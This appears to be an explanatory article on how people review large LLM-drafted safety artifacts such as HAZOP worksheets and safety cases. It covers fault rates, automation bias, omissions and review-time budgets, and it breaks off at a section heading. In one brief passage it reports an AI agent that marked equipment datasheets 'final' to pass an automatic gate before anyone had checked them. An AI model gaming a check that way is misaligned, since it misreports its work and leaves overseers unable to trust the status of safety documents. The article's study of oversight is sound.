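# Human review of large volumes of LLM-generated safety artifacts: what goes wrong and how to organise it

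## What safety artifacts are and what changes when a model drafts them

A safety artifact is a document or table that engineers produce to show that a system is acceptably safe. The main kinds are hazard analyses, sets of safety requirements and safety cases. Regulators and customers in the process, car, aviation, medical device and nuclear power industries ask for them, usually before the system goes into use. Since 2023, researchers and engineers have been trying out large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to draft them. They usually propose keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must check or approve the model's output before anyone relies on it.

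Whether checking a safety artifact is easier than writing one depends on what the artifact is for and what its writers gain from writing it. Having people review a model's drafts sounds safe mostly because checking sounds easier.

### Hazard analyses

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, define a hazard as a condition of the system that may contribute to a loss, given worst-case assumptions about the system or its surroundings. Industry standards supply the structure, but the search itself is a kind of brainstorming, and its results vary with the analysts' experience, attentiveness and creativity. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, claims that five experienced engineers given the same system will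 build five different fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes). A reviewer therefore has no single correct analysis to check a draft against.

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is a standard method in the process industry. A team takes the piping and instrumentation diagram of a plant, picks one pipe or vessel and works through a list of guide words such as NO, MORE, LESS and REVERSE. Combining a guide word with a property of the process gives a deviation, such as "more flow" or "reverse flow". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, what already protects against it and whether the design should change. The team records the answers in one row of a worksheet.

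The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) include a worked example for a fictitious unit that recovers kerosene from used cleaning solvent. A gas furnace heats oil, and a pump circulates the hot oil through a reboiler, which boils the kerosene in a distillation column. One row of that worksheet, in plainer words:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Recommendation |
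|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low flow in the hot oil circuit | Circulation pump fails | Reboiler loses heat; temperature controller opens the gas valve further; furnace temperature rises | None found | Install a flow sensor with an alarm that shuts off the furnace |

The controller measures temperature in the column, not in the furnace, so when the pump stops, the controller adds heat in the wrong place even though nothing in it has failed. Somebody on the team had to trace the loop on the drawing to find this problem.

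Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) comes from ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. Engineers rate each hazardous event for exposure, severity and controllability, then use the ratings to derive an automotive safety integrity level, which determines how demanding the safety requirements must be. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark of LLMs on industrial HARA documents, notes that in earlier work on modelling and generating these analyses, the ratings still depended on expert judgement.

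In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the team assumes that each component fails, one at a time, and works out the effect on the plant. This makes the method good at finding single failures that matter but, according to the New South Wales Department of Planning, poor at finding combinations of failures that lead to an accident.

STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) treats the system as a set of controllers that issue commands. For each command, analysts ask whether giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or stopping it too soon could be hazardous. They call each hazardous case an unsafe control action and write a constraint to prevent it.

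### Safety cases

A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) describe its three parts: a claim that is either true or false, evidence consisting of concrete facts about the system, and an argument that connects the two. Lower claims support higher ones, up to a top claim about the whole system.

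For the kerosene unit, a low-level claim might be "failure of the circulation pump does not overheat the furnace". The evidence could be the revised drawing showing the flow sensor, plus the record of a commissioning test in which engineers stopped the pump and watched the gas valve close. The argument is that the sensor detects the loss of flow and the valve closes before the furnace gets too hot. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of this. Perhaps the engineers ran the test at low load, and at full load the hot furnace walls hold enough heat to damage the oil after the gas has stopped, in which case the evidence is true but doesn't prove the claim.

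Real safety cases are much bigger. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Large cases can take months to write and maintain, which is a major reason people want to automate the work.

### Who writes, who reviews and who assesses

A team normally writes a HAZOP. The New South Wales Department of Planning recommends five to eight people, including the engineers who designed the process, the instruments and the electrical systems, and preferably the manager who will run the plant. The chair should know the method well and be independent of the operator. Sessions should be kept to half a day if possible, because the work becomes tedious. The team writes and reviews the analysis in the same meeting. For example, one person proposes a cause, another objects that the valve fails shut, and the team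 records in the worksheet row what still stands after the objection.

For safety cases, the roles are further apart. Yu and colleagues, following the safety-case researcher Tim Kelly, describe two parties. The organisation developing the system prepares the case and reviews it internally. A certification authority then accepts the case if it finds no major flaw in the reasoning or weakness in the evidence. The independent assessor is this authority or a body that does the same job for it. Assessors judge whether competent people carried out the analysis properly and whether the conclusions follow, without repeating the analysis themselves.

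Part of that judgement depends on who took part in the study. The New South Wales guidelines require a HAZOP report to list the participants with their qualifications and experience, the dates and length of the meetings, and how much of the study any part-time member attended. These details give an assessor much more information than the worksheet alone would.

Reviewing a safety case from outside is hard even without AI, because reviewers usually know the system less well than its developers, and the people who write the case tend to forget this. Yu and colleagues report that reviewers of large cases have to extract the argument from the documents before they can criticise it, a task known in the field as industrial archaeology. They also report that this can lead to superficial reviews of presentation. Such reviews are a serious problem when a model drafts the case, because the presentation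 is then always good, even if the argument is not.

People also learn about a system by writing its safety artifacts. The New South Wales Department of Planning lists two benefits of a HAZOP that don't appear in the worksheet: designers and operators have to explain the plant to each other, and future production staff get training. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, makes the same point about safety cases. He distinguishes struggle that leads to good cases by helping people understand the system from struggle that is merely inefficient. He argues that the sensible automation strategy depends on whether the goal is just the report or the understanding gained by producing it.

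Researchers disagree about how much of the work a machine could take over. Bloomfield thinks some of it is "knitting" that a machine could do once people understand the theories behind the case and know that they apply. He also thinks that searching for defeaters with an LLM can build understanding, though his own trials left him worried that it can displace thinking. Graydon and Lehman (2025), of NASA's Langley Research Center, are more sceptical. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, they argue that the thinking is the hard part and can't be automated, so an LLM could save only "some typing". They call for experiments to test this. Their argument is at least a reason not to count every hour people spend writing as waste.

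### From author to checker

In a hypothetical example, a team at a process plant needs a 200-row HAZOP worksheet for a new unit. Normally, a chair, a design engineer, a process engineer, an electrical engineer, an instrument engineer and the future operations manager would produce it in a series of half-day meetings. If one of them instead gives an LLM the drawings and the process description and gets back a worksheet with every column filled in the same day, the team then has 1,000 cells to check.

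This workflow, in which the model drafts first and people then check the draft, is serial review. In the scheme Diemert and Weber proposed in 2023, an analyst instead asked ChatGPT about one possible hazard cause at a time, read the answers and wrote the analysis personally. Even a wrong answer could help by exposing an unstated assumption in the system description. A wrong row in a finished worksheet is much less likely to do this, because the rows look like conclusions.

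*ChemE-as-Code* (2026), a platform on which AI agents (LLM-based programs that carry out tasks in many steps) do chemical engineering work, contains an agent-written HAZOP of an ammonia plant. It has 67 deviations, 72 scenarios, 59 safeguards and 46 actions. Of its 104 initial risk ratings, 44 are high and 15 very high. Every entry is accurately marked "proposed", since no HAZOP team has yet met to do the human half of the work. However, the project's reviewer found that equipment datasheets had been marked "final" to pass an automatic gate, against the rule that a datasheet stays a draft until someone has checked it.

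The six people at the plant now have to find the errors in the draft, which can go wrong in two basic ways. One is a wrong item, an entry that is false or useless. For example, in the row about the circulation pump, the model might list a low-flow trip as an existing safeguard when the drawing has none. The instrument engineer can check the entry against the drawing and strike it out. Measured rates of such entries in LLM drafts vary widely.

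A missing item is a hazard, cause or argument that should be in the artifact but is not. The kerosene example includes a hazard that is easy to miss. After shutdown the column cools and sucks air back through the condenser vent, and on the next start-up the air can form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapour. If the draft omits that row, reviewers can confirm every row in the worksheet and still approve it without the explosion hazard. To find the gap, they have to take the drawing and ask what happens under reverse flow, as the original team would have done. The guidelines' own example deliberately covers only normal operation, and a full study of start-up and shutdown might recommend more changes. Siddique points out that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis has found all the failures that could lead to harm.

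Some tools make omissions visible. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents an STPA tool in which ordinary software creates one slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The LLM must fill each slot or justify a "not applicable", so it cannot silently skip a type, and a reviewer can see a wrong "not applicable". But the LLM also proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure from which the software builds the slots. If a controller is missing from that structure, the software creates no slots for it and the omission remains invisible.

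The checker therefore has two tasks that call for different behaviour: verifying the draft row by row, and carrying out a fresh search, which is the same work an author does. Siddique argues that verification tends to displace the search because it is bounded and shows visible progress, while the search is open-ended. Graydon and Lehman describe the change of role more cautiously. They say that people who used to generate and review would now supervise, which is a different task, and nobody yet knows how well people perform it.

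### Bainbridge's argument

Concern about human supervision of automation long predates LLMs. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what happens to plant operators when engineers automate process control. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from aircraft flight decks.

She began with designers who regard operators as unreliable. These designers try to remove operators from the system, but can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operators keep the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks for which they may have little support. They must also monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, call a more experienced colleague or take over themselves.

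People are poorly suited to monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also unclear how a human can judge a computer's decision if engineers gave that decision to the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

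Taking over from automation is also hard, because manual skill fades without use. People learn how a plant behaves through use and feedback, and they recall that knowledge less easily the less they use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. Yet operators take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

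Much of this applies to the team with 200 rows. The LLM drafts the routine rows and leaves people the hardest part, which is finding the unusual interactions and missing items. Junior engineers also used to learn to read the drawing by working on the routine rows. Signing a checklist beside each row resembles keeping the operator's log. Bainbridge also speculated about a problem much like that of fluent text. Memory research suggested that people remember information better the more they process its meaning, so she wondered how much operators would learn from a display so well designed that they did not have to think about it.

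Other parts of Bainbridge's argument do not carry over to document review, because her operators faced a running process and some of her strongest points depend on that. The half-hour limit applies to watching for rare events, whereas a worksheet can be read at any time and may contain faults on every page. An operator cannot check a fast computer's decisions in real time, but an engineer can spend an hour on one row, fetch the drawing and call a colleague. Bainbridge also concluded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her paper therefore better supports the conditional claim that reviewers need time and practice, both of which automation tends to remove, than the claim that human review of documents must fail. Siddique expects managers who see a draft appear in minutes to shorten the schedule for the analysis, though he models that pressure and does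 not measure it.

A document reviewer gets less feedback on mistakes than a plant operator does. An operator who misjudges something often finds out the same day, because temperatures drift or alarms sound. No such signal alerts the reviewer to a hazard missing from a worksheet, and the first sign of it may be an incident years after the review.

### Automation bias

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on a machine instead of searching for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers both omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they accept something the machine wrongly asserted.

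At the process plant, the instrument engineer who approves the non-existent low-flow trip makes a commission error. A team makes an omission error if it never considers air entering the cooling column because no row mentions it. The fault in the draft is separate from the reviewer's error, so a missing item becomes an omission error only if the people who should have found it did not look beyond the draft. A reviewer can also miss a false entry because of fatigue, or because nobody on the team knows the equipment, and a warning about automation bias would not fix either problem.

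Definitions differ a little between fields. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses "commission error" only when clinicians follow incorrect advice despite having clinical information that contradicts it. The HAZOP equivalent would be an engineer who accepts the trip despite having the correct drawing. Researchers have measured both kinds of error in experiments outside safety engineering, for instance in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, where the machine's output was a drug alert rather than a 200-row table.

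## Finding out how faulty the generated drafts are

The harm from trusting a draft too much depends on how many of its rows are wrong, so the team with the 200-row worksheet needs a rough fault rate before it can plan its review. It also needs to know what kinds of fault to expect, because a misplaced cell and a missing explosion hazard need different reviewers. Published fault rates vary enormously, partly because researchers have counted different things.

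### What researchers have measured

The most detailed figures on recent models come from the car industry, in *SAFARI*. Its 3,000 cases come from workshops where certified functional safety engineers carried out HARA for real projects. Every case concerns the same malfunction, unintended drive force, but the road, weather, speeds and traffic differ. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each received three worked examples and a scenario, and had to describe the hazardous event, say who was at risk, and rate exposure, severity and controllability. These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D.

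The models were good at naming the people at risk, scoring above 0.93 out of 1 in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. They were much worse at the ratings. GPT-5.5 did best on the integrity level, with a macro-F1 of 0.261 out of 1. Macro-F1 scores each level separately and averages the results, so a model can't do well by always guessing the most common level. The highest plain accuracy was 53%, from a Qwen model. For comparison, the researchers wrote a few crude rules, such as giving the top severity rating whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. These rules scored 0.171 on the integrity level and beat 5 of the 18 combinations.

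*SAFARI* presents the written descriptions as the models' strength, but one of its own scores suggests otherwise. An LLM judge, whose scores correlated strongly with those of certified engineers, compared the causal chain and setting of each hazardous event with the experts' version. No model scored above 0.20 out of 1. In one example, the experts described a car that accelerates on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 m ahead. The model wrote of a straight urban road and left out the distance. Slope and distance both affect whether the driver can avoid the crash. (The scenario printed with this example doesn't mention a slope, so the model may never have received that detail. Either way, the reviewer gets a row about the wrong road.)

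The most dangerous rating errors are those that make a hazard look harmless. "QM" in a HARA means that ordinary quality management is enough and no integrity level applies. When given only the worked examples, the models chose QM for 14.9% of the cases that the experts had put at level A, B or C. The share rose to 41.0% when the researchers also told the models to write out their reasoning before answering. For level C, the highest in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Models also rate hazards too high. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 m ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The experts thought the driver could easily cope and chose level B, while the model rated the situation as hardly controllable and chose D. That error would cost the manufacturer money but wouldn't leave the hazard without protection.

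*SAFARI* gave the models each scenario ready-made, so it can't show what they would miss if they had to generate the scenarios themselves. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) set a more open task, giving four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and Gemini) the same piping and instrumentation diagram and prompt, and asking each for a full HAZOP worksheet. All four worksheets were very similar to an expert's, with F1 scores above 86%, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios in them were valid.

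At those rates, a 200-row worksheet would contain between 126 and 162 invalid rows. This is an illustration, and probably a pessimistic one, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. The contrast between the two scores matters more than either score. A worksheet can share most of its wording with an expert's and still be mostly wrong, because a row such as "pump fails, flow stops, temperature rises" is wrong if it names the wrong pump. A team should therefore ignore any claim about a tool that is based on textual similarity to expert work.

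Older studies used much weaker models, and their headline figures are easy to misread. In 2023, Diemert and Weber asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a simple water heater. They reported that 64% of the answers were useful, but an answer counted as useful if both analysts' final coding marked any of its text as correct and useful. Something incorrect appeared in 59% of the answers, and only 35% of all the words were correct and useful. The share of incorrect words rose from about 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex. That trend matters more than the 64%, because a process plant is much more complicated than a water heater. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) tried to automate as much of a HARA as they could and still found expert review crucial.

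### Six kinds of fault

A single fault rate doesn't separate faults that are visible at a glance from those that can't be found by reading the draft alone. The table sorts faults roughly from easiest to hardest to see, with invented examples from the kerosene unit.

| Kind of fault | Example | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | A consequence stands in the "cause" column | The template and knowledge of the method |
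| Duplicated | "Pump stops" and "loss of hot oil circulation" are separate rows with the same content | The whole worksheet, not one row |
| Generic | "Operator error" as a cause; "train the operators" as a recommendation | A sense of what a useful row would contain |
| Plausible but false for this system | A low-flow trip that the drawing does not show | The drawing |
| Unsupported by the cited evidence | A test at low load cited as proof that the furnace is safe at full load | The cited document and time to think about it |
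| Absent | No row about air entering the column as it cools | A fresh search |

Malformed entries are easy to spot only for someone who knows the method. Anyone can notice the untidy structure that Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes as a common result of simply asking for a list of hazards, but the mistake shown in *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) is harder to catch. ChatGPT listed a failure of a satellite's onboard processing unit as a hazard and then wrote that its hazards followed the STPA guideline. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole satellite, so a component failure is the wrong kind of entry.

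Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, found similar faults in a generated analysis for nuclear power. They had Claude Opus 4.1 invent two accidents in which a steam generator tube ruptures, then analyse how the operators might fail, using a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Two experts in that method reviewed the result and found that the model had skipped the operational narrative and the task analysis, split actions that analysts normally treat as one, and used a "teamwork" category that belongs to other methods. The analysis looked orderly, with six numbered sections and a table of human failures, so a nuclear engineer who didn't know the method might well have passed it.

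Duplicates mostly waste reviewers' time, but they also make a thin analysis look thorough. They are harder to spot in long drafts, such as those from the STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, which listed up to 183 unsafe control actions for one system.

Generic entries are more dangerous than they look. "The system should be safe", an example from the same paper, is harmless because nobody would mistake it for a requirement. But Lee and colleagues found that their models' safeguards leaned heavily towards procedures. In the kerosene worksheet, the useful recommendation is a flow sensor that shuts off the furnace. If the draft recommends regular pump inspections instead, nobody installs the sensor, because the cell already contains sensible advice.

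Entries that are false for the system under review often combine facts that are true of several other systems. For the nuclear accidents, Claude gave one pressure setpoint for starting safety injection and another for isolating the main steam line. Hildebrandt and Arigi point out that the two values may not belong to the same plant design, although each looks believable. The test was difficult because Claude had no plant documents to work from. A model with the right drawings should make fewer such mistakes, but a reviewer can find the remaining ones only by checking the drawings too.

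An unsupported entry may still be true. In its analysis, Claude named the "dominant failure modes" before anyone had calculated the probabilities that would show which ones dominate. Checking that conclusion against the plant would not expose the problem, so a reviewer has to ask what the conclusion is based on and whether that is enough to support it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists a more obvious case, in which a tool cites a safety standard that doesn't apply or doesn't exist.

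### How a narrow prompt creates gaps

A draft can omit a hazard because the model failed to recognise it, or because the model recognised it but left it out when the prompt asked about something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, measured the second kind of omission. The evidence comes mainly from radiology rather than safety analysis.

Shin wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and a dangerous finding, such as air trapped in the chest under pressure. When asked to report all clinically significant findings, four models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Shin calls the drop in reporting rate from the first instruction to the second the inattentional gap.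 It is calculated only from scenarios in which the model reported the finding under the first instruction, to exclude cases where the model simply didn't recognise the finding as significant.

More capable models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under the narrow instruction, although it gave only nine usable pairs of answers for that comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, mentioning it in 83% to 96% of cases, and in 96% even when the prompt expressly forbade it. Shin suspects that companies differ in how they train their models to weigh obedience against safety warnings. If so, a team can't tell from a model's general ability how likely it is to leave things out, and has to test for it.

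Answer length seems to matter. Answers to one narrow question about the nodule averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the other finding, while answers to the open instruction averaged 1,770 characters. A cell in a HAZOP worksheet is usually closer in length to the shorter answers, and a tool that fills the cells one at a time asks the model hundreds of narrow questions. Shin did not test hazard analyses, so it is only a guess that the same thing happens there.

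Diemert and Weber came across something similar, though. Their description of the water heater ended with the sentence "There are no more dangerous events." In preliminary runs without that sentence, ChatGPT also described other dangers, such as the water in the tank freezing.

HAZOP itself consists of narrow questions, and in theory a full set of them covers the plant. But an engineer answering a question about low flow in a HAZOP meeting can also say that the condenser vent worries her. A model's output for one cell may leave out the vent, and if the prompts cover only normal operation, no later prompt will address air entering during shutdown.

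Asking again with a more open instruction helps to find omissions. In 24 of Shin's scenarios, a second model with an open instruction caught every dangerous finding that the first had left out, and it raised three false alerts on 24 clean scenarios. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) reports that omissions in STPA answers fell quickly when a model worked on the same question several times independently and the researchers' procedure merged the results. But Shin's dangerous findings were written in the input, while the air in the kerosene column is not written anywhere on the drawing. Somebody has to work out that a cooling column draws a vacuum, and neither technique is much use if no run of the model does so.

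### NASA's critique and the replies to it

Graydon and Lehman doubt that such studies show LLMs to be useful for safety work. In their May 2025 slides, they survey 14 works on LLMs and assurance arguments, only eight of which describe any study of how well the models performed.

In four of the works, researchers quizzed a model. One group asked 13 questions about the notation for safety arguments, such as how many kinds of element it has. The answers are in online manuals. A model that knows the notation may still be unable to argue that an aircraft is safe.

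Six works tested whether a model could reproduce something people had already written. In one, the model had to find defeaters for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and the researchers reported that it completely identified more than half. Graydon and Lehman object that the published examples were older than the models' training data, so the models may have been repeating them. They add that the examples were small academic ones that left out much of what real aviation standards demand, and that matching a human list only counts as success if the list was good. They conclude there is no evidence of an ability that carries over to full safety arguments in any domain.

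Some of the newer work answers part of this. *SAFARI* uses thousands of de-identified records from industrial projects, which the models are less likely to have seen in training than examples from published papers. Lee and colleagues judged whether scenarios were valid as well as whether they resembled the expert's, and the gap between the two results supports Graydon and Lehman's suspicion of replication tests. However, both studies concern hazard analysis and offer little evidence about safety arguments. Both also score only the model's draft, whereas the plant's files contain the draft after people have reviewed it. Graydon and Lehman's point that nobody has measured how well people do this kind of supervision still applies to both.

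Some other researchers are more positive. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to run STPA on an automatic emergency brake and on a system that manages electricity demand. It found ChatGPT too unreliable to work alone but concluded that it may outperform human experts if the collaboration is carefully designed. Prompts written specifically for STPA made ChatGPT's results more pertinent, though its analyses also tended to be less comprehensive. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) compared LLM-generated safety artifacts with those of experienced engineers and found promise in documentation, traceability and knowledge transfer, with people still providing the expertise. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a second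 systems method on their own and found weaknesses in both.

These positive results are for models working with people, and the poor ones are mostly for models working alone, so the results disagree less than the conclusions suggest. A list in which a third of the scenarios are valid could be quite useful to an analyst who wants ideas and can discard the rest in seconds, but it is a bad worksheet because someone has to establish which third is valid.

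Graydon and Lehman also consider an LLM good enough if it is at least as effective as other ways of doing the job, which might include giving people a checklist of common defeaters. This standard is fair, but it applies to people too, because human analysts also write false and generic rows. A fault rate for LLM drafts therefore means little without one for the team's own work.

### Running a pilot

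The team at the process plant can measure how faulty its own drafts are by running a pilot on a sample, provided that it fixes the model version and the prompt beforehand and repeats the pilot when either changes. No published rate can replace this pilot. In *SAFARI*, wrong QM ratings nearly tripled after a single change to the prompt, so even a rate measured on the same model may not apply to the team's drafts.

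Before anyone opens the draft, two of the engineers choose a couple of sections of the plant and analyse them in the usual way. Any hazard they find that is not in the draft counts as missing. This count is only a minimum, because the engineers may have overlooked some hazards that the model also missed, and estimating the rest takes further methods. Their analysis also provides the comparison with human work that most of the studies lack.

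Someone then picks 50 of the draft's rows at random, puts the engineers' rows into the same layout and wording style, and shuffles the two sets together. Two other experts who know the unit judge every row with the drawing in front of them. They should not see each other's verdicts or know who wrote which row. For each fault, they record which of the six categories it belongs to and what would happen if nobody caught it. Three grades of severity are probably enough: harmless, costly and dangerous. A duplicate row is usually harmless, but the imaginary low-flow trip is dangerous because a team that believes in it will not install a real one. For risk ratings, the experts should also note whether the error makes the hazard look smaller or larger.

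The two experts compare verdicts only after both have finished, and they record how often they agreed before discussing them. *SAFARI*'s pairs of reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations before discussion, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Diemert and Weber calculated agreement after discussion, so their figure doesn't show whether two people would have reached the same verdict separately. If the experts at the plant often disagree about which rows are generic, they need a better definition of "generic" before they can measure the rate of generic rows.

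A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the fault rate. Suppose 5 of the 50 sampled rows contain a dangerous fault. The best estimate is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%, or roughly 9 to 43 rows in a worksheet of 200. That range is narrow enough for choosing reviewers and setting aside time, but far too wide for judging whether the draft is safer than last year's. Finding no dangerous faults in the sample does not show that the worksheet has none. If the worksheet contained ten dangerous rows, a random sample of 50 would miss all ten about one time in twenty, so the team still needs to review the other 150 rows after a clean pilot.

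## Working out whether the review saves time

From the pilot, the team knows roughly how many rows of its draft need fixing. To decide whether the draft is worth using, the team also needs to know how long its engineers take to check a row, repair one and write one from scratch. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a workflow at the Technical University of Denmark that generates about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. If an engineer needs six minutes to check a row against the drawing, checking all 200 takes 20 hours, 60 times as long as generating them.

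### The break-even condition

On the generated route, the team first spends a time *s* on set-up, which covers collecting the drawings, writing the prompts and running the model. It then reads *N* generated rows at *r* per row. A share *p* of the rows turn out to be faulty, and each takes *f* to repair. On the manual route, the team writes *M* rows at *w* each. The draft saves time only if

*s* + *N*(*r* + *pf*) < *Mw*

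Independent review appears on neither side of the comparison, because the plant has to do it however the worksheet is produced. Reading the draft is a separate job, and the time it takes counts towards producing the worksheet. A manager who makes the independent assessor the draft's first reader sets *r* to zero in the calculation, but the work is still there and passes to somebody who knows the plant less well.

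The numbers in this example are illustrative. Writing a 200-row worksheet by hand at 12 minutes a row takes 40 hours, or ten half-day meetings. The model's draft is longer, at 300 rows, and 40% of them need repair. Set-up takes 4 hours, reading takes 6 minutes a row and each repair takes 10 minutes. Using the model's draft therefore takes 54 hours, 14 more than writing the worksheet by hand. A draft of 200 rows with 20% faulty would take about 31 hours and save about 9.

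| Draft | Set-up | Reading | Repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 rows, 40% faulty | 4 h | 30 h | 20 h | 54 h |
| 300 rows, 20% faulty | 4 h | 30 h | 10 h | 44 h |
| 200 rows, 40% faulty | 4 h | 20 h | 13 h | 37 h |
| 200 rows, 20% faulty | 4 h | 20 h | 7 h | 31 h |
| Written by hand, 200 rows | – | – | – | 40 h |

In this example, the draft's length matters more than its accuracy. Halving the fault rate of the long draft saves 10 hours but still leaves it slower than manual work, while cutting the draft to 200 rows saves nearly 17 hours. A 200-row draft saves time as long as fewer than 48% of its rows are faulty, but for 300 rows the limit is 12%. Set-up matters least, especially if the team can reuse its prompts on the next unit.

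At the fault rates Lee and colleagues found, even the 200-row draft would take more than 40 hours, unless the engineers could delete most of the invalid rows instead of repairing them. Even a flawless 200-row draft that needed no set-up would take 20 hours to read, so a better model can't reduce the time below that unless the team decides to stop reading some of the rows.

### Why drafts grow, and what the formula leaves out

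Generated drafts tend to be long because adding a row takes a model almost no extra time. STPA also multiplies the number of items. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions. Four types of unsafe action for each control action give 80 unsafe control actions, and four types of cause for each of those give 320 loss scenarios. Reading all 400 items at six minutes each would take 40 hours. A human team faces the same multiplication but can stop early when a branch is obviously pointless.

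Tool designers sometimes deliberately give engineers more to review. In *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) had their tool write four alternative safety goals for each hazardous event: remove the failure, keep the car out of the situation, make the situation easier to control, or reduce the harm. Engineers then choose among them. The alternatives may well help an engineer who is short of ideas, but the engineer also has to read four goals where the old process produced one.

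The faulty share has to include every row the team would change or delete, and some of those rows are often correct. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had people familiar with STPA label 50 generated loss scenarios for an aircraft's wheel brakes, and 49 were labelled "correct and useful". But the prompt included sample hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to hazards outside the brake example. One concerned a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. An engineer responsible for the brakes would delete that row even if it were correct. For budgeting, the faulty share in this test could be anywhere from 2% to 46%.

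The formula doesn't account for missing items. The 12 minutes per row on the manual route already include the search for them, but on the generated route that search takes extra time. In the favourable 200-row case, the saving is about 9 hours, so a fresh search that takes longer than that would eliminate it. In the workflow that Raeisdanaei and colleagues propose, the engineer deletes the model's bad entries and then adds more "according to the STPA process as normal". If "as normal" means a full analysis, the draft adds reading time and saves little writing time.

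The formula also works only if both sides count the same people. Forty hours of meetings with six engineers take 240 person-hours. If one engineer reviews the 300-row generated draft alone in 54 hours, the review appears to take less than a quarter of the person-hours, but most of that difference comes from using one engineer instead of six. The team could also have one engineer write the worksheet by hand, but it normally uses six so that the other five can raise objections.

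### What happens under a deadline

Suppose management allows 24 hours for the 300-row draft, and set-up takes 4 of them. Reading at 6 minutes a row would take 30 hours, so the reviewers can't finish at that speed even if they repair nothing. They speed up to 2 minutes a row and finish reading in 10 hours. The remaining 10 hours are enough to repair only 60 of the 120 faulty rows, so the team can meet the schedule only by leaving the other half unrepaired.

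This assumes that people reading three times as fast still notice every fault. If at 2 minutes a row they notice only 48 of the 120 faulty rows, they repair those in 8 hours and finish in 22 hours, two hours early, with 72 unnoticed faults still in the worksheet. A review that found no faults would finish in 14 hours and look like the best result. Time sheets therefore can't show whether a draft saved time, because they record no time for missed faults.

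If reviewers slow down to 4 minutes a row within the same 24 hours, reading takes all the time left after set-up and the team repairs no rows. To have time for repairs as well, the team needs a later deadline, more reviewers or fewer rows.

### Reading speed and faults found

Software engineers have long asked whether people miss more when they read faster. In 1976, Michael Fagan, who introduced formal inspections at IBM, gave working rates of roughly 100 to 150 lines of code an hour. In 2006, the tool vendor SmartBear published a study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. When reviewers went faster than about 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

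That result could arise because people read simple code faster and simple code has fewer defects to find. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk dealt with part of this problem in 2009, using records from a training course in which programmers reviewed their own programs. After allowing for differences in the programmers' ability, they still found that slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects.

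These are older studies of another task, and a HAZOP team can't use them to work out how many minutes a row needs, because a line of code isn't equivalent to a worksheet row. A code reviewer has most of the relevant material on the screen, while the instrument engineer may spend most of the six minutes finding the right drawing. The studies still make it hard to believe that the team could cut reading time by two thirds and find just as much.

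### When software companies write faster than they review

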